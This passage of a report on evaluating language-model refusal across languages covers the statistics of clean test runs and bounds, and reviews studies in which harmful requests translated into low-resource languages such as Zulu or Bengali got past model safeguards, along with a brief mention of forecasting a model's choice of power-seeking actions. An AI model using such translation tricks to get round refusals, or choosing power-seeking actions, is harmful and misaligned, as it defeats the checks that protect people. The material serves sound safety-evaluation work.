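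This method separates an item's own shift in difficulty from the overall difficulty of its language, which helps a test designer decide which translations to repair. It does not detect a shift that affects every item equally, because it treats that shift as part of the language's difficulty. An evaluator of refusals has to add the item's shift and the language's difficulty back together, since a harmful answer does the same damage whether the one request or the whole language is harder. "Equal ability" is also less clear here than in a school, because the same models take every version and the language itself affects their performance.

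### Averages and single cases

Two rankings can agree well on average even when many individual items change position. In Dhar and colleagues' maths data, the difficulty rankings in any two languages had an average correlation of about 0.50. The researchers also used data from one language to pick the more informative half of the problems, then checked how well that half ranked models in another language. The resulting ranking closely matched the full test's, with a median correlation of 0.95, even though nearly half the problems they checked had shifted. A shortened test like this is useful for comparing models but gives little assurance about any particular problem.

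Koopman and Braeken distinguish two ways to order groups of items by difficulty. In a weak order, the groups' average pass rates keep the same ranking at every level of ability. In a strong order, every item in an easier group is also at least as easy as every item in a harder group. They applied the distinction to a grammar test that 210 children took in Norwegian. The test had 20 blocks of four questions, each block meant to be harder than the one before. After moving one misplaced block from 15th to 19th place, they found no significant reversals between block averages, but individual questions still broke the order. Questions from one block did so in 30 comparisons with questions from other blocks, about 10% of that block's total. In the worst reversal, a question from a supposedly easier block had a pass rate 44 percentage points below that of a question from a harder block.

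A language in a refusal test is a group of this kind, and the requests are its items. Suppose a model refuses at these rates:

| Language | Requests about malware | Requests about weapons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| English | 100% | 90% | 95% |

Yoruba is the harder language on average. That is enough if the developer claims only that the model refuses at least 90% of an even mix of these requests in either language. It is not enough for a claim about weapons, because the model refuses all weapons requests in Yoruba but answers one in ten in English, and an attacker who wants help with a weapon will use English. When someone can choose the request, the claim requires an order that holds request by request, with each request at least as hard in Yoruba as the same request is in English. It does not require the full strong order, in which a Yoruba request about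 shoplifting would have to be harder to refuse than an English one about nerve gas.

Averaging over systems causes the same problem. Suppose three systems each pass case A 60% of the time, and pass case B 90%, 90% and 30% of the time. Case A is harder on average, with a pass rate of 60% against 70% for B, but the third system does far worse on B. A safety claim about the third system therefore has to rely on which case is harder for that system.

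Average rankings are still a useful starting point. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into tenths by estimated difficulty and tested Qwen3 models, which they had not used to make the estimates, on each tenth. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth to the hardest. A ranking from older models can therefore apply to new ones, at least for large groups of questions where individual reversals cancel out.

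### Looking for reversals in data

Myszkowski remarks that test publishers and users generally assume a common order of items without checking it. Checking takes data from many test-takers who have all attempted the same items. The procedure that Koopman and Braeken describe for single items runs as follows:

1. Rank the items by average pass rate, or by a theory chosen in advance.
2. Take two items and score each test-taker on all the *other* items. This score stands in for ability.
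3. Divide the test-takers into groups with similar scores.
4. In each group, compare the pass rates on the two items. A significantly lower pass rate on the supposedly easier item is a reversal.
5. Repeat for every pair. If there are reversals, remove the item involved in the most of them and start again.

Myszkowski found only three significant reversals in the Raven puzzles, all between the first puzzle and a later one. A common order of difficulty lets an examiner stop once a person starts failing, and the study also tested this shortcut. Scores from stopping after two failures in a row correlated at 0.999 with full scores. Stopping after a single failure reduced the correlation to 0.735, since even good solvers sometimes slip on an easy puzzle.

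Once the items have passed this check, a coefficient called H^T measures how consistently test-takers follow the order. It equals 1 on a perfect Guttman scale, and analysts usually treat anything under 0.3 as too inconsistent to use. The Raven puzzles scored 0.475 and the six distress questions scored 0.09. A high value doesn't show that the items pass the check, because H^T can be well above zero even when curves cross. The grammar test, for example, scored 0.69 despite many reversals between single questions.

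The check can also miss reversals. With only 210 children, Koopman and Braeken could usually form just two ability groups, which may have hidden smaller reversals. And because the procedure averages over test-takers with similar scores, "the same order for everyone" means the same average order at every level of ability. If two equally able systems had opposite weaknesses, those weaknesses could cancel out in the average.

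An evaluator can avoid the last problem by giving an AI system the same case many times, which would not work with a child who remembers the question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 5 runs per problem for their largest model and 50 for the smaller ones. This difference matters a great deal, because a system that fails a case 10% of the time will pass every run in 59% of five-run tests but in only 0.5% of fifty-run tests.

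To check the ranking behind the Yoruba test, an evaluator could take 100 harmful requests, translate them into Yoruba and ten other languages, and run each version 50 times. That makes 55,000 runs and 1,000 comparisons between the Yoruba version of a request and the same request in another language. At the usual 5% significance level, the other language could appear harder than Yoruba in up to about 50 comparisons by chance, so the evaluator should run those pairs again. A reversal that persists refutes the request-by-request ranking for this system. If none persists, the results support the ranking for requests and languages similar to those in the sample.

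## How far a pass on the hardest case limits the failure rate elsewhere

A model that refuses every harmful request in a Yoruba test may still fail on other harmful requests in Yoruba. For example, a model that fails on one request in a thousand has about a three in four chance of refusing all 300 requests in a test. A test with no failures therefore gives only an upper limit on the failure rate in Yoruba. If Yoruba is the hardest language for the model and monotone difficulty holds, that limit also applies to the easier languages.

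### What a clean run shows

If a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a certain complication can conclude only that its rate is below about 10%.

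*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean trials, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, has enough prompts for that, and a clean run on all of them would bound the rate at about 0.6%. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials.

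The trials have to be independent draws from the requests that the claim covers. If an evaluator writes ten versions of each of 30 requests, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, the 300 prompts amount to only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Grading mistakes also loosen the bound. If a grader missed about one failure in six, as the MLCommons panel did, 299 trials without a recorded failure would bound the true rate at about 1.2%.

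Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a cautious bound, such as a 95% bound, can lead to worse decisions when someone uses it as a best guess in later calculations. A developer who expects a million harmful requests and multiplies by the 1% bound will plan for 10,000 failures. If the developer instead starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the same 299 clean trials give an expected rate of 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point meant to be neutral, gives 0.17%. Because such starting points can give different answers, Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from whatever information is available about the rate. The bound is still the right figure for a safety claim, because such a claim is about how high the rate could be.

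A hard test can also provide more evidence per trial than an easy one. Kaur measures a clean result by how far it shifts the odds between an unsafe model and an acceptable one. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts that the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and the acceptable one 0.05%, the same shift would take about 4,400 clean trials. As with hard cases in political science, a clean result is not evidence of safety if both kinds of model are equally likely to produce it.

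### Ten languages

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model answers fewer than 1% of harmful requests in each of ten languages. If monotone difficulty holds and the developer knows that Yoruba is the hardest of the ten, 299 trials in Yoruba with no harmful request answered are enough. Otherwise the developer has to test all ten, and the number of trials depends on the exact claim.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean trials per language | Total |
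|---|---|---|
| All ten rates are below 1%, given monotone difficulty | 299, in Yoruba only | 299 |
| All ten rates are below 1%, with no such assumption | 299 | 2,990 |
| A separate 1% bound for each language that comes out clean, with all the published bounds true together | 528 | 5,280 |

The second row needs no correction for multiple tests, although statisticians usually demand stricter tests when there are many of them. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, shows why with the example of an upholstery fabric that has to meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. A buyer who tests each property at the 5% level, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test, will accept a substandard fabric at most 5% of the time. Similarly, the developer makes a false claim only if a language with a failure rate of 1% or more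 has no failures in its 299 trials. That happens at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other nine languages to have no failures either can only lower the chance of a false claim.

The correction matters if the developer plans to publish a bound for every language with no observed failures, even if others fail. If all ten languages had failure rates of exactly 1%, the developer would publish at least one false bound about 40% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% allowance by ten. This leaves 0.5% for each language, which requires n = 528, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.005. Under monotone difficulty, the developer needs no correction even for separate bounds, because if the bound for Yoruba is true, so are the other nine.

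### When an easier case fails slightly more often

Monotone difficulty seldom holds exactly, but the argument can survive small violations if the evaluator knows how small they are. Let the slack, η, be the most by which a supposedly easier case may fail more often than the case labelled hardest, h:

f(c) ≤ f(h) + η for every c in the target class.

After n clean trials on h, the upper bound on the failure rate in every other case is about 3/n + η, where η is the slack. With 299 clean trials in Yoruba and a slack of 2 percentage points, the model might answer up to 3% of harmful requests in English. More trials in Yoruba reduce only the 3/n term. If the slack is half a point, the developer can reach a 1% bound with 598 clean trials, but if it is one point or more, no number of trials is enough.

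A developer who reports 1% without knowing η has therefore made a claim only about Yoruba, not the other nine languages. The developer cannot safely assume that η is zero, because some of the models in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* were weakest in English.

Measuring the slack for a single model takes more trials than it saves. To show that the slack is at most half a point, the developer has to test the other nine languages too. The final claim depends on two bounds, either of which could be wrong, so each needs 97.5% confidence for the claim to keep 95%. That takes 736 clean trials per language, or 7,360 in total, compared with 2,990 for testing the 1% claim directly. The developer saves trials only by reusing the result for later versions. If the slack is no larger in those versions, each needs just 736 trials in Yoruba, and by the third version the running total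 is slightly below that of direct testing (8,832 against 8,970). But the slack could well grow, because a developer who finds that a model is weakest in Yoruba will probably train it further in Yoruba, which may leave some other language as the weakest.

### What evaluation costs when nothing links the cases

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove how many trials an evaluation can require when no assumption connects the cases. They consider m environments, each a known distribution of inputs, such as harmful requests in one language. The evaluator wants to estimate the failure rate in every environment to within ε. In the worst case, this takes a number of trials at least proportional to m/ε², so ten times as many environments require ten times as many trials, and halving the permitted error requires four times as many.

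The proof uses a model whose behaviour in one environment gives no information about its behaviour in any other. For each environment, a separate coin flip sets the failure rate at either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε. An evaluator who estimates a rate to within ε can tell which of the two it is, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² trials. The evaluator has to do this for each of the m environments. Estimating only the highest failure rate takes no fewer trials, because any of the environments could have it.

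These figures apply to failure rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest. Rates near zero take fewer trials to bound if no failures occur. A 1% bound then takes 299 trials, rather than the 10,000 given by 1/ε². Without linking assumptions, the total number of trials still rises in proportion to the number of environments, as in the ten-language example.

This result does not apply under monotone difficulty, which rules out the independent coin flips. If the evaluator knows that Yoruba is the hardest language, no other failure rate can exceed Yoruba's, and the amount of testing needed for an upper bound no longer depends on the number of languages. The individual rates remain unknown. If the model fails 12% of the time in Yoruba, its failure rate in English could be anything from 0 to 12%. Testing the easiest language as well can narrow the range a good deal. If the model fails 10%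 of the time in the easiest language, its failure rate in every other language is between 10% and 12%.

Overlap between environments also lowers the cost. Students and lawyers may ask a chatbot many of the same things in different proportions, so one set of test prompts can serve for both. The evaluator draws prompts from a common pool q and, for environment i, multiplies each result by p_i(z)/q(z), which is how much likelier prompt z is in that environment than in the pool. Wu and colleagues show that the number of trials needed is then at most of the order of

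(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance of error and V measures how far the most unusual environment is from the best common pool. If no group is more than twice as likely to send any prompt as the pool is to supply it, 1 + V is at most 2, however many groups there are. If the environments share no inputs, 1 + V equals m and the saving disappears. Languages are close to this second situation, because hardly any prompt is both a Yoruba request and an English one.

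Some safety claims are about every input instead of an average, such as the claim that a model never reveals a certain password. Wu and colleagues prove that black-box tests, which use only inputs and outputs, cannot certify such claims in general. Suppose that inputs are strings of 40 bits, about 1.1 trillion in all, and that a system fails on a block of 274,000 consecutive inputs at a random position. An evaluator who tries a million inputs will miss the whole block about three times in four. Knowing that the system is simple doesn't help, because a very small program can produce this flaw by checking whether the input lies between two numbers.

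This is consistent with the rule of three, by which a million random trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3 in a million. The system in the example fails on only 1 input in 4 million. That rate may be tolerable if inputs arrive at random, but not if an attacker can find the block. Wu and colleagues proved their result for Boolean circuits (networks of simple logical operations) and expect similar limits for neural networks.

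They also give an exception, parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. So if the evaluator knows that a system computes some parity function, ten random tests would expose a wrong one 99.9% of the time. Language models' failures are not spread so evenly. A jailbreak may work on a model that answers nearly all ordinary inputs safely.

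### Manski's bounds

Economists who study schooling have a similar problem. They can observe what people earn, but not what the same people would have earned with more or less schooling. Manski (1997), in *Monotone Treatment Response*, worked out what follows if more of a treatment never lowers anybody's outcome. Someone who left school after 12 years and earns $20 an hour would then have earned at most $20 with 10 years of schooling and at least $20 with 16. Manski assumed nothing about why people end up with the schooling they have.

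To apply this to refusals, replace years of schooling with levels of difficulty. Suppose that an evaluator tries each request at only one level, z. Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, set out Manski's bounds as a formula, which for the failure rate at level t becomes

Σ_{s≤t} P(fail given z = s) P(z = s) ≤ P(fail at t) ≤ Σ_{s≥t} P(fail given z = s) P(z = s) + P(z < t).

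For the upper bound, the evaluator counts the failures seen at level t or harder and assumes every request tried at an easier level would have failed at t. For the lower bound, the evaluator counts the failures seen at level t or easier and assumes every request tried at a harder level would have passed at t. Suppose the evaluator tries 600 requests in Yoruba and gets 6 failures, then tries 400 different requests in English and gets 2.

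| Language | Lower bound on the failure rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| English (easier) | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Yoruba (harder) | 0.8% | 40.6% |

The bounds for English are tight because every test was at least as hard as an English one. Yoruba's upper bound is loose because the evaluator never tried 400 of the requests in Yoruba. If all 1,000 tests had been in Yoruba, the hardest-case inference would give an upper bound for English equal to the failure rate in Yoruba, and the lower bound would be zero.

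Manski's assumption is that no request is harder in English than in Yoruba, which is stricter than necessary for a claim about averages. But the evaluator does not have to assign requests to languages at random, so the bounds hold even if the English requests were unusually mild. The formula takes the observed shares as exact, so an evaluator with few tests has to add a margin for chance.

Assuming only monotone response often leaves a range too wide to be useful. Earlier researchers had also assumed that people who choose more schooling would earn at least as much, on average, as people who choose less if both groups had the same amount of schooling. Okumura and Usui report that the range still contained almost all existing estimates of what schooling adds to wages. They then added the assumption that schooling has diminishing returns, which cut the upper bounds to between 39% and 80% of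 their previous size.

The survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the bounds. For 299 clean trials in Yoruba, the bound on the failure rate in English would be 100% with no assumption, 6% with a slack of 5 points, 2% with a slack of 1 point, and 1% with monotone difficulty. Readers could then pick the assumption they find credible.

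### Picking the wrong case from a pilot

An evaluator may pick the hardest case by running a small pilot, trying a few dozen prompts in each candidate language and choosing the language with the most failures. A pilot this small can easily pick the wrong one. Suppose a model's true failure rates are 6% in one language and 4% in another, and the evaluator tries 50 prompts in each. The safer language will show more failures about 24% of the time, and the two will tie another 17% of the time. An evaluator who then tests only the safer language at length may conclude that the failure rate is below 5% in both, without knowing that the other language's rate is 2 points higher than that of the language tested. To reduce the chance that the safer language shows more failures to 5%, the pilot would need about 600 prompts in each language.

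It is often better to test several candidates than to choose between them. By Berger's argument, an evaluator who requires a pass in every candidate language does not need to make any of the tests stricter. In this example, testing both languages with 299 trials each takes 598 trials, about half the 1,200 needed to choose between them.

A pilot with many candidates also overstates the failure rate of the one that looks worst. If a model fails 5% of the time in each of ten languages and a developer tests each language with 50 prompts, the highest observed failure rate will be about 10% on average. If the developer then retrains the model and retests only that language, the rate will probably fall to about 5% even if the retraining did nothing. To get a fair baseline, the developer therefore needs to run fresh trials in that language before retraining.

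### Rare failures at scale

A low failure rate still allows many failures when a model has many users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer will give one a day, on average, if it handles a million queries a day. Most of the failures may occur in easier languages. If a model fails on 1% of 2,000 harmful requests in Yoruba and 0.01% of a million harmful requests in English, it gives 20 harmful answers in Yoruba and 100 in English.

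Repeating the same request can have a similar effect. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Measuring failure rates this low takes an impractical number of clean trials. By the rule of three, an upper bound of one in a million requires about 3 million trials without a failure. Kaur calculates that if a failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials could not halve its odds relative to a rate half as large. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on realistic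 prompts, also loses precision when the misbehaviour is rare enough.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures from a much smaller test. They use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refused in the test may still have a small elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. They assume, based on extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima), that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold, and they estimate that factor from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

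For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when queries are ten times rarer. The method assumes this pattern continues, so it predicts at least 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000. A developer who saw no failures in a test of 1,000 queries would then expect a deployment with 100,000 to include a query that produces the failure about one time in ten.

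To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to get instructions for making it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When forecasting the risk of the most dangerous query, the method underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries and so depends mostly on typical ones, underestimated it 72% of the time. They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking and other misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

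Most of the misuse forecasts were for the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their predictions of when the highest elicitation probability would pass 0.5 were correct 75% of the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the approach beyond language models and fine-tunes the system so that forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate.

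The largest deployments that Jones and colleagues simulated had at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the billions a popular model receives. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. A forecast from Yoruba queries therefore describes the worst query in a larger batch of similar Yoruba queries. Applying it to English still requires monotone difficulty or a known slack.

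## Whether the language with least data is the hardest case for refusal

Evaluators who want to test refusal in the hardest language usually pick one with little training text. This practice goes back to two studies from October 2023, which both gave OpenAI's models harmful requests with no jailbreak added.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated AdvBench's harmful prompts into 12 languages with Google Translate, gave them to GPT-4, and translated the answers back into English. They sorted the answers by hand into harmful, refused and unclear. The prompts got harmful answers 1% of the time in the original English, at most 14% of the time in any high- or mid-resource language, and 53% of the time in Zulu.

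The study's better-known figure, the 79% mentioned earlier, counts a request as answered if it worked in any of four languages: Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani. Counted the same way, four high-resource languages reached 11%. The gap is large whether the languages are counted together or separately, but 79% is the success rate for an attacker who tries all four low-resource languages. Testing only one of these languages would have found a failure rate between 16% and 53%, depending on the language.

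*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set that later studies still use. It has 315 English requests, which native speakers translated into nine other languages. Languages counted as low-resource if they made up less than 0.1% of a public web crawl, high-resource if they made up more than 1%, and medium-resource in between. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 4% of plain requests in the high-resource languages other than English, 11% in the medium-resource ones and 15% in the low-resource ones.

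These averages rise in the expected order, but the rates for single languages do not:

| Language | Resource level | Harmful answers, ChatGPT | Harmful answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Vietnamese | High | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Thai | Medium | 18.1% | 5.1% |
| Bengali | Low | 28.3% | 12.7% |
| Swahili | Low | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Javanese | Low | 8.6% | 11.4% |

Javanese has less text online than Bengali, but an evaluator who chose it as ChatGPT's hardest case would have needed a margin of almost 20 percentage points to cover the worse results in Bengali. Drug makers test tablets at both ends of a range. Doing the same with English and Javanese would not have helped, because ChatGPT did worse in Thai and Bengali than in either of them.

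Bengali was not the hardest language for every request. ChatGPT answered 89 of the 315 requests harmfully in Bengali, but 141 in at least one language, so 52 requests got a harmful answer in some other language and not in Bengali. The topic also mattered. ChatGPT did unusually badly on questions about weapons in Bengali and on questions about drugs in Thai.

### Understanding a request and refusing it

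Yong and colleagues think their result is probably due to mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to an area that its safety training does not cover. A model may learn enough Zulu from general text to answer a request without having learned to refuse it. They say they showed how the attack works but not why, since OpenAI had not disclosed how it trained GPT-4.

The explanation does not predict that the language with the least data will be the worst. A model has to understand a request before it can help with it, and understanding also declines as data runs out. The rate of harmful answers is therefore a product:

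harmful answers = share of requests handled × share of those answered harmfully.

Yong and colleagues' labels allow a rough split, if an unclear reply means that GPT-4 could not handle the request:

| Language | Clear replies | Harmful share of the clear replies | Harmful share of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Scots Gaelic | 88% | 49% | 43% |
| Zulu | 70% | 76% | 53% |
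| Guarani | 34% | 47% | 16% |
| Hmong | 33% | 86% | 29% |

GPT-4 refused harmful requests least often in Hmong, but it gave more harmful answers in Zulu because it could understand Zulu. In Hmong, it often only named the language or translated the request into English. On this account, the riskiest language is one that the model reads well but that rarely appeared in its refusal training, and which language that is will change as models improve. A later model that read Hmong fluently but had no additional refusal training in Hmong might answer most harmful requests in that language.

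Two of the open-weight models that Deng and colleagues tested show how much the ranking of languages depends on training. Vicuna, which had no specific safety training, gave harmful answers to 57% of requests in English and 23% in Bengali, where three quarters of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Because Vicuna refused few requests to begin with, its rate of harmful answers depended more on how well it understood the language, and the rate was highest in English. SeaLLM-v2, which its developers had trained on Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese, gave harmful answers to 4% of requests in Thai and 6% in Javanese, but 26% in Bengali and 30% in Swahili.

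Such training can work with few examples. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 examples spread over ten languages, and its average rate of harmful answers outside English fell from 10% to 4%. A developer who reads that low-resource languages are weak points can therefore improve refusal in the ones that researchers usually test, which makes those languages worse choices for a hardest case.

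### The gap in newer models

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, reran MultiJail on 13 models, most of them released in 2025 or 2026, and collected 81,900 responses. For each model they subtracted the rate of unsafe answers in high-resource languages, this time including English, from the rate in low-resource ones:

| Gap in percentage points | Models |
|---|---|
| −1.5 to −1.1 | Qwen 3, Kimi K2, Llama 4 |
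| −0.5 to +0.7 | GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 2 9B |
| +2.8 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| +8.8 | Mistral Large 3 |
| +9.4 | EXAONE 3.5 7.8B |
| +17.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |

Lee and colleagues summarise this by saying that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is within one point. That is true for OpenAI and Anthropic, but their own figure for Gemini 3 Pro shows it is false for Google. The old pattern is still strong in Mistral Large 3 and two small models.

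Across all 13 models, the unsafe rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. Lee and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). That is odd for a sample this large, because a gap of 2.3 points would be about six standard errors if the responses were independent. They are not, since the same requests recur across models and languages, but the p-value is still weak evidence that the average gap has disappeared. The figures for individual models are more informative.

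Even a gap of zero between two groups of languages is weak evidence about any single language, as ChatGPT's results in Swahili and Bengali showed. A gap of one percentage point also matters more than it seems to, because adding it to a 1% bound doubles the bound to 2%.

MultiJail also leaves out the languages with the least data. It includes Bengali, which has about 285 million native speakers, but not Zulu, Hmong, Guarani or Yoruba. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained models on it or on similar requests in the same languages.

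*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reviews 50 studies and reaches the opposite conclusion, that safety is still markedly weaker in low-resource languages. It attributes this to uneven pre-training, too little preference data from native speakers, and refusals that transfer poorly across languages. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because several of the review's main examples come from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or involve jailbreaks, which can change how languages rank on safety. But the review also describes a failure that a translated English test would probably miss. GPT-OSS-20B, a more recent open-weight model from OpenAI, told users in Hausa that toxic local products were safe for people.

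### Models that refuse least in English

The largest study of plain requests across languages is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, which tested 16 closed models from five families on MultiJail. Most models ran at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 graded the roughly 1.9 million responses.

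English was the least safe language for 22 configurations, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Different settings of the same model behave much alike, so counting models is fairer. With one setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. The GPT models often followed the older pattern, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese.

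The reversal was large for Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. With reasoning switched off, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. An evaluator who tested Grok in Bengali and applied the result to English would have underestimated the English rate by about 10 points, or nearly 17 without reasoning.

Grok may have been safer in Bengali only because it understood less. To test this, the researchers had another model check Grok's replies for signs of confusion, such as a request for a translation or an answer on an unrelated subject. It found them in about 2% of replies in the three low-resource languages. Without those replies, the unsafe rates were 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali, so open confusion does not explain the reversal. However, the check counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, so it could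 not detect a model that half understands a request and refuses as a precaution. The study had no matching set of harmless requests, which would have revealed such refusals.

The researchers repeated the work on 53 of the configurations with XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful requests. Again 22 were least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had dropped out. The reversal is therefore not limited to MultiJail or to Grok. A model's hardest language on one set of requests may also not be its hardest on another, so measuring the ranking once may not be enough. The researchers do not identify the mechanism, but they suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

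### One safety trait, several orders of languages

To separate the possible causes of a failure, the study extends the two-parameter model from item response theory:

P(safe) = σ(α(θ + δ − β − γ − τ)).

Here θ is the system's general robustness, and δ is how much stronger or weaker the system is in the given language. The request's hardness in English is β. The language adds a general difficulty γ, and τ is any further difficulty this request has in that language. As before, α is the discrimination. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

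The researchers tied the scale to the 40 requests whose difficulty varied least between languages, much as Dhar and colleagues did with maths problems. They also used a statistical penalty that keeps τ near zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

In this model, a request is harder in Bengali than in English when γ + τ is greater than δ. Suppose that α = 1, θ = 3, β = 0, and γ = 0.5 for Bengali. With some invented values for the other terms:

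| System and request | Failure rate in English | Failure rate in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| System A (δ = −0.5), ordinary request (τ = 0) | 5% | 12% |
| System B (δ = 1), ordinary request (τ = 0) | 5% | 3% |
| System B (δ = 1), request that is harder in Bengali (τ = 2) | 5% | 18% |

The two systems are equally robust in English, but the languages rank differently for each system, and a single awkward request reverses the ranking again for system B.

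Before fitting the model, the researchers checked whether refusal is one trait or several, using factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying causes behind many correlated results. They required the first factor to be at least 3 times as strong as the second to treat safety as a single trait. It was 7.4 times as strong on MultiJail but only 3.3 times as strong on XSafety. A system that refuses one kind of harmful request generally also refuses others.

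A single refusal trait supports the hardest-case inference because a pass on difficult requests is evidence of a high θ, which lowers the expected failure rate on every other request. If declining to explain bombs and declining to explain fraud were unrelated, a pass on one would not be evidence about the other.

Some of that evidence carries over to new languages. The researchers hid all the results from one language and predicted them from the rest. The predictions had an AUC of 0.875, meaning that in a random pair of one safe and one unsafe response from the hidden language, the safe one has the higher predicted chance of being safe 87.5% of the time. Methods that relied on each language's own failure rates did no better than chance. With no data from the hidden language, the predictive model has to rely on how robust each system is and how hard each request is, and these evidently matter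 in much the same way across languages.

An AUC measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. If every failure rate in the hidden language were twice the predicted one, the AUC could stay the same, so a high AUC does not limit how high the failure rates there could be. The single trait also ranks systems, not languages. The reversals in Grok and DeepSeek enter through δ, which remains even with a common θ.

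Individual requests also vary. After allowing for each language's overall effect, the study found that in each language, fewer than half of the requests outside the 40 were harder than in English. The share was highest in Javanese, at 44%, followed by Swahili at 34% and the other seven languages at between 17% and 27%.

Some of the largest gaps come from bad translations. In Bengali, a question about how to hot-wire a car became a question about how to warm one. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali as poor or unintelligible. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so cleaning up the test set would remove some extreme cases but leave most of the differences.

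Systems were, however, less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a request on some runs and answering it on others. A language that looks no worse than English on a single attempt may therefore be worse when an attacker can repeat the request.

### Graders that err more in some languages

Comparing languages also requires a grader that works equally well in all of them. Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK examined this in a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. They translated over 6,000 prompts and tested the models in ten languages. Both an automated grader and human reviewers judged the answers.

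Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, report that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, with the rate of acceptable answers within roughly 10 to 15% of the English rate. Over a third of the English prompts were jailbreaks, so this figure does not measure plain requests alone. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. The Canadian reviewers found answers that were acceptable in English but not in Cantonese about as often as the reverse.

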